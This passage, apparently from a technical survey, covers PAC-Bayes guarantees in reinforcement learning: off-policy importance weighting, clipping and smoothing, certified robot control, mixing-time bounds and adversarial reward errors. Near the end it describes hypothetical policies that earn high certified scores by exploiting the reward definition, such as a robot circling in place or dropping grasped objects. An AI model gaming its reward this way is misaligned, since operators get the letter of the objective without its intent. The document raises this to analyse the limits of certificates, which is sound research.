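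*Taming the Noise in Reinforcement Learning via Soft Updates* (Fox, Pakman and Tishby, 2016) gives more direct evidence about actual errors. It proposes G-learning as an alternative to Q-learning, which estimates the value of each action in each state from experience, without a model of the environment. To update an estimate, Q-learning adds the reward just received to the highest estimated value in the next state. Early in training these estimates are noisy, and the highest is likely to be too high, like the estimate for the winning wording of the standard reply. The error then spreads back to earlier states, and much of the agent's learning goes into correcting it.

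G-learning penalises deterministic policies at the start of training. It replaces the highest estimated value with the exponential average (1/β) ln E_ρ[e^(βG)], where G is the estimated value of an action and ρ is the reference policy. Suppose four actions are equally good and their estimates have independent, normally distributed errors with a standard error of 1. The highest estimate is then too high by 1.03 on average, while the exponential average with a uniform reference and β = 0.5 is too high by 0.18. But a small β also causes errors when actions differ. If one action is worth 2 and the other three are worth 0, the exponential average is 0.71 instead of 2, even with perfect estimates. The penalty therefore has to fade as the estimates improve, which agrees with the growth of the best λ in the derivation.

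Fox and colleagues show that their method reduces bias in the value estimates and speeds up learning in noisy environments. This supports using an information penalty while estimates are poor. Their results do not give a PAC-Bayes guarantee for the final policy, which may use a lot of information once the penalty has faded.

### The reference policy has to come first

The derivation requires the operator to fix the reference policy without looking at the surveys. Tishby and Polani's method breaks this condition because its action prior is the policy's average over states, and the policy depends on the rewards. This choice of prior keeps the information term small, but it can invalidate a guarantee.

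The hundred equally good wordings illustrate the failure. There is only one state, so an operator who always sends the best-looking wording has a policy identical to its own average, and the information term is zero. The bound would then reduce to Hoeffding's limit for a wording fixed in advance, and the adopted wording breaks that limit in about half of all data sets. A uniform reference policy raises the information term to 4.6 nats and makes the guarantee valid.

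Current work on language models still has this requirement. *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation* allows any prior over the model's parameters that is independent of the evaluation prompts and the answers sampled for them.

An operator can recover most of the benefit of an adapted reference policy by listing several in advance. Suppose the prior picks one of five reference policies at random and follows it for the whole crossing. One of the five is uniform, and each of the others keeps to a single lane. Always using the second lane then takes ln 5 = 1.6 nats of information instead of 13.9, and the limit on the gap falls from 0.225 to 0.141. Any other policy takes at most 1.6 nats more than it would with the uniform reference alone. The choice of reference adds this information only once, however many steps the crossing takes, so over long episodes the addition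 is small compared with the reduction from a well-matched reference. The operator can also learn the reference policy from some of the surveys and compute the bound from the rest, as with the split priors for neural networks.

The environmental part of information-to-go causes a milder problem. A prior that treats each next state as independent and uniform is still valid if the operator fixes it in advance, but it assigns probability to impossible crossings. In the field, where the chosen lane determines the next position, this prior would double the information counted for a fixed path to 27.7 nats and raise the limit from 0.225 to 0.29. This is a good reason to count only control information in a robustness argument.

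### Who has complete reward tables?

Few agents repeatedly receive an independent estimate of the reward for every action in every state. The review *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists three difficulties that separate reinforcement learning from the usual setting of PAC-Bayes bounds. The data within an episode are correlated, the policy influences which states the agent visits, and estimates of the return can have high variance. The derivation avoids all three by assuming independent surveys, known dynamics and a narrow range of returns.

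The assumption is less restrictive than it first appears, because the cells of a table can be measured separately. If an operator can test cells at will, the first measurement of every cell can serve as the first table, the second measurements as the second, and so on. Surveying the field's 40 cells 200 times this way takes 8,000 measurements. The figures within one table may depend on each other in any way, as long as the tables are independent. The method suits a laboratory, a simulator with known dynamics and noisy scores, or a panel of people who rate every option. If some cells have fewer measurements than others, the simple version can use only as many tables as the least-measured cell has measurements, although separate margins for each cell could use the remaining data.

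Experience gathered while acting is much harder to use. *PAC-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Trains Generalizable Policies* (Zitouni, Hennequin and colleagues, 2025) replaces the independence assumption with one about how quickly the process's dependence on its past fades, and obtains non-vacuous guarantees for modern reinforcement-learning agents. This shows that PAC-Bayes guarantees do not require complete reward tables, but not that control information is a general measure of robustness to reward noise.

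An agent that learns from its own actions also leaves gaps in the table. A robot that kept to the second lane on all 200 crossings would have 200 figures for each cell in that lane and none for the other 30 cells. The operator couldn't calculate V̂(π) for a policy that uses another lane, even if that policy needed little information.

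## What can be guaranteed when only the chosen action's reward is seen?

If the robot had picked its lane at random instead of keeping to one, even with very unequal probabilities, the operator could estimate the reward of any policy from the robot's crossings. The operator would need to record each state, the action taken, the probability that the old policy, called the logging policy, would choose that action, and the reward. Researchers call such records logged bandit data, after the "one-armed bandit", or slot machine, because a gambler sees only the payout of the lever they pull. In the simplest case, each request involves one decision, so no action affects a later state.

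### Importance weighting

Suppose the old help desk software sent wording A with probability 0.99 and wording B with probability 0.01, and B settles 60% of requests. Among 10,000 records, about 100 concern B. To estimate what always sending B would earn, the operator counts each success with B 100 times and ignores the records of A. In general, importance weighting divides each reward by the probability b(a|s) with which the logging policy chose the action, and multiplies it by the new policy's probability:

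r̂(π) = (1/n) Σ [π(aᵢ|sᵢ)/b(aᵢ|sᵢ)] × rᵢ.

The estimate is unbiased because the logging probability cancels. An action with true reward R(a) appears with probability b(a) and is weighted by π(a)/b(a), so it contributes π(a)R(a) on average. This works only if the logging policy gives nonzero probability to every action the new policy might take.

The price is a much noisier estimate. The standard error for always sending B is 0.077, compared with 0.005 if the operator had sent B to all 10,000 customers. The bounds deteriorate even more. If no logging probability is below ε, each weighted reward lies between 0 and 1/ε, and Flynn and colleagues give the square-root form as

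R(Q) ≥ r̂(Q) − (1/ε)√((KL(Q‖P) + ln(2√n/δ))/(2n)).

With 10,000 records, a divergence of 5 nats and δ = 0.05, the square root is 0.026. For ε = 0.01, the bound on the gap is therefore 2.6, which is vacuous. Reducing the bound to 0.026 would take roughly 10,000 times as many records.

### Clipping and the direction of its bias

A simple remedy is to clip the weights, for example by replacing every weight above 10 with 10. The weighted rewards then lie between 0 and 10, and the limit on the gap falls to 0.26. But clipping biases the estimate, because rare actions count for too little.

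When rewards are never negative, this bias does not invalidate a lower bound. Clipping never increases a weight, so it never increases the estimate, and the clipped estimate's average cannot exceed the true reward. Any guaranteed minimum for that average is therefore also a guaranteed minimum for the true reward, and the operator doesn't need to know the size of the bias. The guarantee may still be too low to be useful. For the policy that always sends B, the clipped estimate averages 0.06 instead of 0.6.

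When rewards are negative, clipping biases the estimate upward, which is the wrong direction for a guarantee. Suppose the operator scores a settled request as 0 and an unsettled one as −1. Always sending B then has a true reward of −0.4, but the clipped estimate averages −0.04. A policy that avoided every logged action would get an estimate of 0, the best possible score. Adding 1 to every reward before weighting solves the problem.

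London and Sandler (2018), in *Bayesian Counterfactual Risk Minimization*, clip the logging probability instead of the ratio, dividing by b(a|s) or a threshold τ, whichever is larger. The estimate for a posterior then equals the average of the estimates for the policies in it, as their PAC-Bayes argument requires. Clipping the ratio for the averaged policy would break this equality.

### Using the variance

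The square-root form treats weighted rewards as if they often reached both ends of their range. In fact an action with a weight of 100 appears in only 1% of records. The variance of a weighted reward is at most 1/ε, whereas the square of its range is 1/ε². Bernstein's inequality takes advantage of this. For a λ fixed in advance and no larger than nε, it leads to

R(Q) ≥ r̂(Q) − (e − 2)λ/(nε) − (KL(Q‖P) + ln(1/δ))/λ.

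With the best λ, the gap grows as 1/√ε instead of 1/ε. *PAC-Bayesian Analysis of the Exploration-Exploitation Trade-off* introduced this improvement for bandits. The Seeger–Maurer form has a similar advantage because dividing the weighted rewards by their maximum puts their average close to 0, where the divergence between two coin-flip distributions grows quickly as their means move apart.

The table compares the bounds using an invented example, in which a new policy takes one action for each request and earns a true reward of 0.9. The old policy chose that action with probability 0.5 for 95% of requests and 0.01 for the other 5%. The posterior has a divergence of 5 nats from the prior, and policies drawn from it nearly always agree. The table assumes 10,000 records, δ = 0.05 and estimates equal to their expected values.

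| Bound | Estimated reward | Guaranteed reward |
|---|---|---|
| Square-root, full weights | 0.90 | none |
| Square-root, weights clipped at 10 | 0.86 | 0.60 |
| Bernstein, full weights | 0.90 | 0.42 |
| Bernstein, weights clipped at 10 | 0.86 | 0.71 |
| Seeger–Maurer, full weights | 0.90 | 0.50 |
| Seeger–Maurer, weights clipped at 10 | 0.86 | 0.72 |
| Logarithmic smoothing, λ = 0.01 | 0.88 | 0.80 |

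London and Sandler's own bound guarantees only about 0.26. It is tight when the average weighted reward is near its maximum, but here the maximum is 10 and the average is below 1. They suggest that a Bernstein-type bound might do better, and in the table it does.

### Smoothing the weights

Clipping treats weights of 11 and 100 alike if both exceed the cap. *Logarithmic Smoothing for Pessimistic Off-Policy Evaluation, Selection and Learning* (Sakhi, Aouali and colleagues, 2024) studies a broad class of alternatives. The only requirement is that the adjusted reward lie between zero and the full weighted reward, so any bias is downward, which is the safe direction. One alternative is the method in *Exponential Smoothing for Off-Policy Learning* (2023), which raises the logging probability to a power below 1 before dividing by it. Another, implicit exploration, adds a small constant to the logging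 probability.

Logarithmic smoothing replaces each weighted reward x with ln(1 + λx)/λ. With λ = 0.01, a weighted reward of 2 becomes 1.98 and one of 100 becomes 69. The choice of a logarithm makes the proof almost trivial. For a policy fixed in advance, the average of 1 + λx is 1 + λR(π), so the product of these terms over n independent records averages exactly (1 + λR(π))ⁿ. In the proof of the basic PAC-Bayes bound, one can therefore set

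h(π) = Σ ln(1 + λxᵢ) − n ln(1 + λR(π)).

The average of e^h over data sets is exactly 1, however large the weights. The remaining steps are the same as before, and they give

R(Q) ≥ r̂_λ(Q) − (KL(Q‖P) + ln(1/δ))/(λn),

where r̂_λ is the smoothed estimate. The range of the weights has disappeared from the bound. Large weights still do harm, because smoothing reduces them most.

Sakhi and colleagues prove that, for a policy fixed in advance, their logarithmic smoothing bound is never looser than the one for implicit exploration with the same λ. The difference can be very small, and in the example above both guarantees round to 0.80. In one of their experiments, which also evaluated a fixed policy, implicit exploration gave most of the improvement that logarithmic smoothing made over an earlier bound based on clipping. With 256 records, the relative distance between the bound and the true value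 was 0.362 for logarithmic smoothing, 0.373 for implicit exploration and 0.917 for clipping. With 16,384 records, it was 0.035, 0.041 and 0.138.

Each method came with its own bound, so an estimator can appear better in such comparisons only because its bound has a better proof. *Unified PAC-Bayesian Study of Pessimism for Offline Policy Learning* (2024) addresses this by using one framework to analyse the different ways of adjusting weights.

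### Bounds without λ

Several of these bounds need a λ fixed before anyone sees the data. Gouverneur, Oechtering and Skoglund (2025), in *Refined PAC-Bayes Bounds for Offline Bandits*, remove it by dividing the possible KL divergences into intervals one nat wide. They choose the best λ for each interval in advance and give intervals with larger divergences a smaller share of the failure rate. The first of their two bounds limits the gap to

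(1/ε)√((KL(Q‖P) + ln(4π/(3δ)))/n),

where π is the number 3.14. This removes the √n inside the logarithm but doubles the weight of the divergence. For ε = 0.01 and the earlier figures, the limit is 3.1, slightly worse than the 2.6 of the square-root form, which has no λ either. At δ = 0.05 the new bound can be tighter only with more than about 31,000 records, and then only for small divergences.

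Their second bound is of the Bernstein type and should be more useful, but its stated condition excludes every useful case. At δ = 0.05, the condition requires nε to be below about 0.25, so the log would be expected to contain the rarest action less than once, and the bound is vacuous. The proof restricts λ to values below 1, although Bernstein's inequality allows values up to nε, so a repair looks possible.

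The practical need for such bounds may be modest. Flynn and colleagues found that a sensible λ fixed in advance gave better Bernstein bounds than either splitting the data or using a union bound over a list of values. Whenever there were enough data for a non-vacuous bound, the result hardly depended on the exact λ.

### Choosing the best guarantee

Logged data make the selection effect worse because the estimates for rarely tried actions are the noisiest, so those actions are the most likely to look good by luck. Suppose the old software sent its usual wording with probability 0.9 and each of ten others with probability 0.01. The usual wording settles 60% of requests, and each of the others settles 50%. With 10,000 records, the highest estimated reward among the ten averages about 0.61. An operator who picks the wording with the highest estimate will therefore switch to a worse one about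 half the time.

Pessimism means choosing the policy with the highest guaranteed reward. With logarithmic smoothing, λ = 0.01 and a uniform prior over the eleven wordings, the usual wording has a guarantee of about 0.54. A rare wording with an estimate of 0.61 has a guarantee of only 0.37, so the operator keeps the usual one. A rare wording would need an estimate of about 0.86 to be chosen, which is very unlikely if it settles half of all requests.

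When all the guarantees hold, the chosen policy's true reward is at least its guarantee, which is at least the guarantee of the truly best policy. The operator therefore loses at most the difference between the best policy's true reward and its guarantee. This difference depends on how well the log covers the best policy, so poor coverage of bad policies does no harm. An operator who maximises the estimated reward instead needs good coverage of every candidate.

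Pessimism can also lead the operator to miss improvements. If one of the rare wordings actually settled 70% of requests, its guarantee would typically be about 0.43, so the operator would still keep the usual wording. The solution is to try the promising wording more often and collect new records.

Sakhi and colleagues tested the rule on 110 simulated logs. For each log, each method chose among a faulty logging policy, an ideal policy and two policies learned from the data. Methods that maximised an estimate sometimes chose a policy worse than the logging policy. The pessimistic methods never did, and the one based on logarithmic smoothing chose the best policy about as often as the better of the two estimate-maximising methods.

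The same rule can be used to train a policy. London and Sandler centre the prior on the logging policy, which is allowed because that policy existed before the records. Maximising the guarantee then favours policies with high estimated reward and penalises the squared distance between their parameters and the logging policy's. In their experiments with image data, this penalty worked better than the usual one on large parameters whenever the logging policy was better than random choice.

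Sakhi and colleagues also trained policies by maximising the bound directly, as in *PAC-Bayesian Offline Contextual Bandits With Guarantees* (2022). Over 200 logs, the guaranteed improvement was on average 26% of the gap between the logging policy's reward and a perfect reward, and the true improvement was 37%. The operator could therefore typically know before deployment that the new policy was better than the logging policy.

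### Offline certificates and online regret

Flynn and colleagues compared the available bounds on problems with known answers. In the simplest, each of ten actions gave a reward of 1 with a fixed probability and 0 otherwise, and the log had 1,000 records. A second problem had states described by ten numbers and a log of 10,000 records. The Seeger–Maurer bound gave the highest guarantees, and maximising it produced the best policies. Clipping helped only when the logging policy favoured some actions over others, because a uniform logging policy produces no weights extreme enough to require clipping.

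They then turned four classification data sets into bandit problems with 10 or 11 actions, where a correct label earned a reward of 1, and trained neural networks with two hidden layers of 200 units. They used half the data to choose the prior and the clipping threshold, and the other half to compute the certificate. On PenDigits, a set of handwritten digits, the true reward was 0.94 and the certificate was 0.91. The certificates were generally better than those of two alternatives that used a held-out test set, though one of them did about as well on one problem. This result is stronger than the one for the language-model judges, where a small held-out test could give a tighter guarantee. However, the networks were small, and the experimenters knew the logs' action probabilities exactly.

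The results were poor for online learning, where an algorithm learns while it acts. Here the bounds limit regret, the total reward lost compared with always taking the best action. With ten actions and 10,000 steps, the algorithms designed from PAC-Bayes bounds had regret bounds more than ten times their actual regret. The Bernstein bound for an exponential-weights policy was about 14,000, although regret cannot exceed 10,000 in that many steps. The algorithms also did much worse than the standard method EXP3, whose regret was about 415.

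The main cause is the limit on the variance. An online algorithm explores less as it learns, so ε falls and the largest possible weight rises. For EXP3, ε is about 0.003 by the last step, which allows a variance of about 630 in the regret estimate. The algorithm mostly plays actions it has tried often, and experiments suggest a variance of about 20. Even with a proof of this smaller figure, the PAC-Bayes bound for EXP3 would be about 4,500. An offline certificate is also easier to obtain, because it uses the rewards and divergence measured on one log, whereas these regret bounds must hold before any data exist.

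Since the survey's 2023 journal version, most progress has been offline. *Sequential Off-Policy Learning with Logarithmic Smoothing* (2025) covers the intermediate case, in which an operator deploys a policy, collects a new batch and retrains. It notes that the 2024 bound does not allow retraining on all past batches, and that one of that bound's error terms remains even if the logging policy is already the best. The new method changes the estimator and converges faster. Gouverneur and colleagues leave new regret bounds to future work.

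### Mutual information as a measure of complexity

Tishby and Polani had conjectured that PAC-Bayesian analysis could justify penalising the mutual information between states and actions. As the operator who memorised 1,000 requests showed, this information cannot simply replace the divergence between distributions over policies. In 2011, Seldin, Auer and colleagues, in *PAC-Bayesian Analysis of Contextual Bandits*, used a result that connects the two. For N states and K actions, there is a prior for which every policy satisfies

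KL(Q‖P) ≤ N × I(S;A) + K ln N + K ln K,

where I(S;A) gives every state equal weight.

One such prior first draws how many states get each action, then draws a rule with those counts. Few rules use the same action almost everywhere, so each such rule has a fairly high prior probability. The information needed to specify a rule is at most N times the entropy of its action frequencies, plus the two terms in K. If the policy also randomises within states, it spreads its probability over many rules. This reduces the information needed by the randomness in each state, leaving N times the mutual information.

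For the memorising operator, with N possible requests and 1,000 memorised ones, the mutual information is about (1,000/N) × ln 2, which is tiny when N is large. Multiplying by the factor N gives 693 nats, the divergence that the valid bound required. The terms in K also account for the reference policy's dependence on the data, which would otherwise invalidate the guarantee.

The gain depends on having many more states than actions. With 100 states and 20 actions, the terms in K add up to 152 nats, while the entire complexity term for any deterministic rule is 300 nats under a uniform prior. The new prior is therefore better only if the mutual information is below about 1.5 nats. With 10,000 states and 20 actions, a policy that divides the states equally among three of the actions has a complexity term of about 11,200 nats, compared with 30,000 under the uniform prior.

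Seldin and colleagues built an online algorithm on this result. In each state it follows a Gibbs policy whose reference is a running average of its own action probabilities, which approximates the Blahut–Arimoto algorithm with little computation. They tested it with 100 states and 20 actions, where the best action in a state gave a reward with probability 0.6 and the others with probability 0.5. Regret grew more slowly when there were fewer distinct best actions across the states. The algorithm beat learning each state separately except in the hardest case, where each of the 20 actions was best in some state and it did almost as well.

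The bound on the loss in a single round became informative after a million rounds in the easiest case and after four million in all cases. Even then it was loose, since no action in this experiment could lose more than 0.1 per round. Seldin and colleagues attribute this to the same crude limit on the variance used in the other online bounds.

Their analysis supports the conjecture for problems in which each state arrives at random, regardless of the agent's earlier actions. The proof does not cover agents whose actions determine the states they face next, which were Tishby and Polani's main interest.

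## What can be certified for policies that act over many steps?

When a policy's actions affect later states, the rewards within a run depend on each other. If a walking robot falls at step 20 of 500, the zero rewards for the remaining 480 steps all result from that one fall. The basic PAC-Bayes proof fails for such rewards at its first step, which multiplies the exponentials of n rewards and requires those rewards to be independent.

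Treating rewards within an episode as independent when they are not can make a margin far too small. Suppose an operator runs a fixed policy for 100 episodes of 500 steps, with a reward between 0 and 1 at each step. If all 50,000 rewards were independent, Hoeffding's inequality with δ = 0.05 would give a margin of 0.005 for the average reward per step. If only the episodes are independent, the margin is 0.122.

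### Whole environments as samples

*PAC-Bayes Control* (Majumdar, Farid and Sonar, 2020) avoids the problem by counting each environment as one sample. An environment includes anything outside the robot that affects a run, such as the positions of obstacles, the object to be grasped or a gust of wind. The robot acts in each environment for a fixed time, and the whole run gets one score between 0 and 1. The steps within a run may depend on each other in any way, because the proof requires only that the environments be independent. The Seeger–Maurer form then applies unchanged, with n as the number of environments.

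The operator must be able to score every candidate policy in every training environment, which usually requires a simulator. These scores are equivalent to the complete reward tables in the minefield example.

In one experiment, a simulated wheeled robot had to drive for five seconds among 20 to 40 obstacles without a collision. Majumdar and colleagues used 50 simple steering rules, a uniform prior and δ = 0.01, and measured the true success rate on 100,000 new environments.

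| Training environments | Certified success rate | Measured success rate |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 82.2% | 91.3% |
| 500 | 86.5% | 91.6% |
| 1,000 | 87.9% | 91.2% |
| 10,000 | 90.4% | 91.7% |

Another test used steering rules with ten adjustable parameters. With 100 training environments, the measured success rate rose slightly to 92.5%, but the certified success rate fell to 77.6%.

In a harder task, a robot arm grasped objects using a grip that a neural network chose from a depth image. With 2,000 simulated training objects, the certificate was 70.6%, and the arm grasped 82.0% of 1,000 new objects. The same network trained without the KL penalty grasped about 78%, so the penalty may also have improved the policy. Part of the gap between 70.6% and 82.0% comes from an allowance for estimation error. The operator can't calculate the posterior's average score exactly, so Majumdar and colleagues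 estimated it from 1,000 random draws and subtracted about 5 percentage points. More draws would reduce that allowance, even with the same training objects.

Gradient descent needs a score that changes smoothly, so it can't train directly on a yes/no outcome. Majumdar and colleagues therefore trained these networks and steering rules on a smooth substitute, such as the distance to the nearest obstacle, and computed the certificate from actual successes. The bound still applies because it holds for every posterior.

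The assumption most likely to fail is that future environments resemble the training ones. For a small drone, a bound computed from 1,000 simulated environments certified a success rate of at least 88.6%, and the real drone succeeded in 18 of 20 flights. This is encouraging, but at the 95% level it is compatible with a true success rate as low as 72%. The theorem covers only simulated flights. Whether the guarantee carries over to real flights depends on how accurately the model describes the drone's motion. The drone also had no obstacle sensor, so a computer simulated one using positions from a motion-tracking system.

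Majumdar and colleagues extend the bound to new environments whose distribution has a limited KL divergence from the training distribution. The operator certifies a success rate for the training distribution, then finds the lowest rate that the permitted divergence allows. For example, a divergence of 0.082 nats can lower a rate of 93% to about 81%. They tested the extended bound by making the obstacles larger. With 5,000 training environments, the ordinary certificate for the original obstacles was 93.0%. Even a policy trained on the larger obstacles succeeded only 92.1% of the time, so the ordinary certificate would probably have been too high for the larger obstacles. The extended certificate was 80.3%, and the policy it covered succeeded 91.8% of the time.

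The experimenters could calculate the divergence because they had designed both sets of obstacles, but an operator sending a robot into unfamiliar buildings would have to assume a limit on the divergence. *Ergodic Control and Controlled Diffusion for Robot Learning* (2026) describes later robotics work that used PAC-Bayes bounds both to certify and to train policies. It also stresses that the guarantee depends on how the data arose.

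For a language model, a prompt can be treated as the environment and the whole answer as one run. The expected reward for even one prompt is an average over far too many answers to list. *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* addresses this additional difficulty.

### Mixing time

An operator without a supply of separate environments can try to measure a process's mixing time, which is the number of steps after which the state hardly depends on where the process started. If the mixing time is short, a long run contains many nearly independent stretches.

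*PAC-Bayesian Policy Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning* (Milani Fard, Pineau and Szepesvári, 2012) used a related quantity, the forgetting time, to extend PAC-Bayes bounds to continuous states. In its analysis, n steps with a forgetting time of τ count as roughly n/τ independent steps, so 50,000 steps with a forgetting time of 100 count as about 500.

Their bound concerns a value function, an estimate of the future reward from each state under a given policy. A reward k steps away is multiplied by γᵏ, where the discount factor γ is below 1, so later rewards count less. At each step, the operator compares the value of the present state with the reward received plus γ times the value of the next state. The average squared mismatch, corrected for chance and divided by (1 − γ)², limits the squared error of the value function. For γ = 0.99, this division multiplies the mismatch and its margin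 by 10,000.

Milani Fard and colleagues used the bound to decide how far to trust a prior from an earlier task, and reported the errors of the resulting estimates instead of certificates. In a simulation of a weak car climbing a hill, the prior was still useful after the engine's effect doubled. The method's average squared error was 1.03, compared with 2.35 for the new data alone. When a change in the reward made the prior misleading, the method gave it little weight, and its error was 0.07, compared with 2.38 for ordinary Bayesian inference and 0.03 for the new data alone. The results were less clear in a simulation of electrical stimulation to treat epileptic seizures. For a policy of no stimulation, the method's error was 0.69, compared with 0.86 for Bayesian inference and 0.54 for the data alone.

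Zitouni and colleagues bound the return directly, which avoids the division by (1 − γ)². Suppose there are T independent episodes of H steps and each reward lies between 0 and R. If V(Q) and V̂(Q) are the true and estimated discounted returns, then with probability at least 1 − δ every posterior Q satisfies

V(Q) ≥ V̂(Q) − R√(τ(KL(Q‖P) + ln(√2/δ))(1 − γ^(2H))/(T(1 − γ²))).

The proof first limits how much the average return can change if one step changes. A different reward at step h changes it by at most γ^(h−1)R/T. An inequality by Daniel Paulin turns these limits into a limit on the exponential average of the gap, with τ as the penalty for dependence between steps. The change-of-measure inequality then completes the proof, as in the basic proof. The penalty τ is a multiple of the mixing time and is at least 4 by definition.

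Zitouni and colleagues used γ = 0.99, δ = 0.1 and 100 episodes of 500 steps for each certificate, so the largest possible discounted return is about 99R. If all 100 episodes count towards the bound and the KL divergence is zero, the margin is 2.3R for τ = 4 and 36R for τ = 1,000. With a divergence of 50 nats, the margin is 10R for τ = 4, and the bound is vacuous for τ = 1,000.

Since the episodes are independent, the operator could treat each episode's return as one sample and use McAllester's form, which doesn't depend on the mixing time τ. This bound is tighter than the mixing-time bound once τ exceeds about 100 to 200, depending on the divergence. A mixing-time bound is most useful when the process mixes quickly or when there are few separate episodes.

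### Training with the bound

PB-SAC, the algorithm of Zitouni and colleagues, adds this bound to soft actor-critic (SAC), a standard method for controlling simulated robots. SAC trains one network, the actor, to choose actions and others, the critics, to estimate how much reward those actions will bring. The posterior in PB-SAC is a normal distribution centered on the actor's parameters. To explore, PB-SAC often draws several policies from the posterior and follows the one whose action the critics rate highest.

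Every 20,000 steps, the program runs the current policy for 100 new episodes, estimates the mixing time and splits the episodes into two parts. It uses the first part to adjust the posterior's centre and widths so that the guaranteed return rises, and the second to compute the certificate. The adjusted centre becomes the new actor. The program then keeps the actor fixed while the critics learn to evaluate 256 policies drawn from the posterior. Without this pause, performance fell after each update and recovered only slowly. From time to time, the program moves the prior towards the posterior to keep the divergence from growing too large.

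Zitouni and colleagues tested PB-SAC on four simulated robots, training for a million steps on each. They plot the certified and measured returns as curves. On HalfCheetah, a running robot, the certificate became informative within 100,000 steps and tightened as training went on, though it widened again while performance fluctuated. The certificates for Hopper, Walker2d and the four-legged Ant followed a similar pattern. PB-SAC performed about as well as SAC on these tasks, and better on a version of Ant with long-delayed rewards.

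The assumption about the mixing time is the most likely to fail, because nobody knows the true value. PB-SAC estimates it from how quickly the correlation between rewards fades, compares this with the correlation between features of the state, and keeps the largest estimate so far. An estimate that is too high only loosens the bound, but one that is too low gives a false guarantee. Suppose the floor is slippery in half of the episodes. Within an episode, the rewards may fluctuate quickly around a steady level, so the process appears to mix within a few steps. But the floor affects the robot until the episode ends, so the true mixing time is infinite. Zitouni and colleagues also tried fixed values of τ from 1 to 1,000. The tightest certificates came from τ = 1, which is below the smallest value the theorem allows.

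The importance weights are a second reason to doubt the certificates. The 100 episodes come from one policy, but the certificate is for policies drawn from the posterior, so the program has to reweight the returns. An episode's weight is the product of the probability ratios at all its steps. Changing one late action can therefore change the weighted return of the whole episode by much more than the γ^(h−1)R that the proof allows for. Clipping the weights would at least bias the estimate in the safe direction, but PB-SAC rescales them relative to each other, which can make a weight larger than its true value. Until a proof covers these weights, the certificates are better treated as evidence that such bounds can be informative than as strict guarantees for these robots.

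The KL term is also unnecessary in the certificates, because the program computes each one from episodes that played no part in choosing the posterior. It could therefore use the posterior as the prior, which would reduce the divergence to zero. The KL penalty may still be useful in training, but for certification, a plain test on the second part of the episodes would give a smaller margin.

### Evaluation episodes for a finished policy

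The simplest way to certify a policy is to freeze it and run it for some new episodes. Because the policy doesn't depend on those episodes, the operator needs no prior and no mixing time. For returns scaled to lie between 0 and 1, the kl form of the bound limits kl(measured‖true) to ln(1/δ)/n, where n is the number of episodes and 1 − δ is the confidence level. If 100 episodes have an average return of 0.90, the true average is at least 0.81 with 95% confidence.

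Tasdighi and colleagues also freeze the policy, but they certify predictions of its return rather than the return itself. They trained simulated robots for 300,000 steps, then ran each finished policy for 100 episodes to compute the certificate and 100 more to test it. A separate neural network learned to predict the discounted return from each state the robot visited. The certificate puts an upper bound on the average squared error of these predictions, with a total failure rate of 3.5%. It doesn't put a lower bound on the return, so a robot that always fell over immediately could get an excellent certificate because its return would be easy to predict.

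The table compares an ordinary split prior with the recursive method in six stages. Its values are averages over five training runs for the fully trained policies, with errors scaled by the largest return observed.

| Robot | Split prior: measured error | Split prior: certified limit | Recursive: measured error | Recursive: certified limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 0.045 | 0.060 | 0.041 | 0.074 |
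| HalfCheetah | 0.036 | 0.049 | 0.039 | 0.066 |
| Hopper | 0.064 | 0.117 | 0.054 | 0.116 |
| Humanoid | 0.085 | 0.206 | 0.089 | 0.244 |
| Walker2d | 0.056 | 0.076 | 0.046 | 0.076 |

These averages do not support Tasdighi and colleagues' conclusion that more stages generally give tighter certificates. The split prior has the lower average certificate on three robots, and the methods are about equal on the other two. The results are mixed for policies saved a third of the way through training. The recursive method lowered the average certificate from 0.29 to 0.19 on Walker2d but raised it from 0.76 to 1.47 on Hopper. The certificates did separate predictable policies from unpredictable ones, since for fully trained policies their correlation with measured error was above 0.9 on almost every robot.

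The weakest assumption is that the states within an episode are independent. To reduce the dependence, Tasdighi and colleagues kept only every third or fifth state. But with γ = 0.99, the return from one state consists of five rewards plus 95% of the return from the state five steps later. These two returns are nearly equal, so the effective number of independent samples is much closer to the number of episodes than to the number of states kept.

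This greatly affects the size of the certificate. The split prior leaves 50 episodes for computing the bound. If the scaled error can lie anywhere between 0 and 1, and the operator counts each episode's average error as one sample, the Seeger–Maurer form gives a limit of at least 0.22 for a measured error of 0.045, even with a divergence of zero. The reported 0.060 for Ant could not be certified under these assumptions. An operator who fitted the predictor on the first 50 episodes and applied a plain confidence interval to the other 50 would get 0.17.

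Tasdighi and colleagues state the inequality behind a plain confidence interval but compare their certificates only with other PAC-Bayes bounds, so their method has no demonstrated advantage over such an interval. As with the language-model judges, a held-out test can also give a tighter guarantee than a PAC-Bayes bound that uses the same data to choose and certify the policy. In the grasping experiment of Majumdar and colleagues, testing on 1,000 new objects gives a guarantee of about 78%, compared with 70.6% from the PAC-Bayes bound at the same confidence level. But the PAC-Bayes certificate used no test objects, which saves time if the attempts must be run on a physical robot.

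### The reward as defined

All of these methods take the reward function as given, so a certificate can be high even if the policy does not do what the operator wants.

In the driving task, the robot succeeds if it avoids every obstacle and wall for five seconds. It can turn tightly enough to drive in a circle with a half-metre radius, and the area around its starting point is always clear, so it could get a perfect score by circling there without crossing the field. With 10,000 training environments, a policy fixed in advance to do this would have a certified success rate of more than 99.8%. The grasping task counts an object as grasped once the arm has lifted it two centimetres, so a policy that then dropped every object could also have a high certified success rate.

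## What if the reward errors are chosen to do the most harm?

The sampling bounds treat errors in the estimated reward as random. Other researchers assume that an adversary chooses the errors after seeing the agent's policy, and calculate how much reward the agent is still guaranteed. If the adversary is limited in a particular way, this guaranteed reward is the agent's expected reward minus KL/β, which is also the objective that an agent with an information penalty maximises.

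### Deriving the worst case

Consider a single decision. Let r(a) be the estimated reward of action a, π the agent's policy and ρ the reference policy. The adversary subtracts an amount Δ(a) from the reward of each action. Some of these amounts may be negative, which raises the reward. The only restriction is that the average of e^(βΔ) under the reference policy must be at most 1. The lowest expected reward the adversary can cause is then

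min E_π[r − Δ] = E_π[r] − KL(π‖ρ)/β.

The change-of-measure inequality from the PAC-Bayes proof, with h = βΔ, gives half of this result. It states that βE_π[Δ] is at most KL(π‖ρ) + ln E_ρ[e^(βΔ)]. The restriction makes the logarithm zero or negative, so the adversary can never take away more than KL/β. For the other half, suppose the adversary chooses

Δ(a) = (1/β) ln(π(a)/ρ(a)).

Then ρ(a)e^(βΔ(a)) equals π(a), and these probabilities sum to 1, so the choice satisfies the restriction. Its average under π is exactly KL/β.

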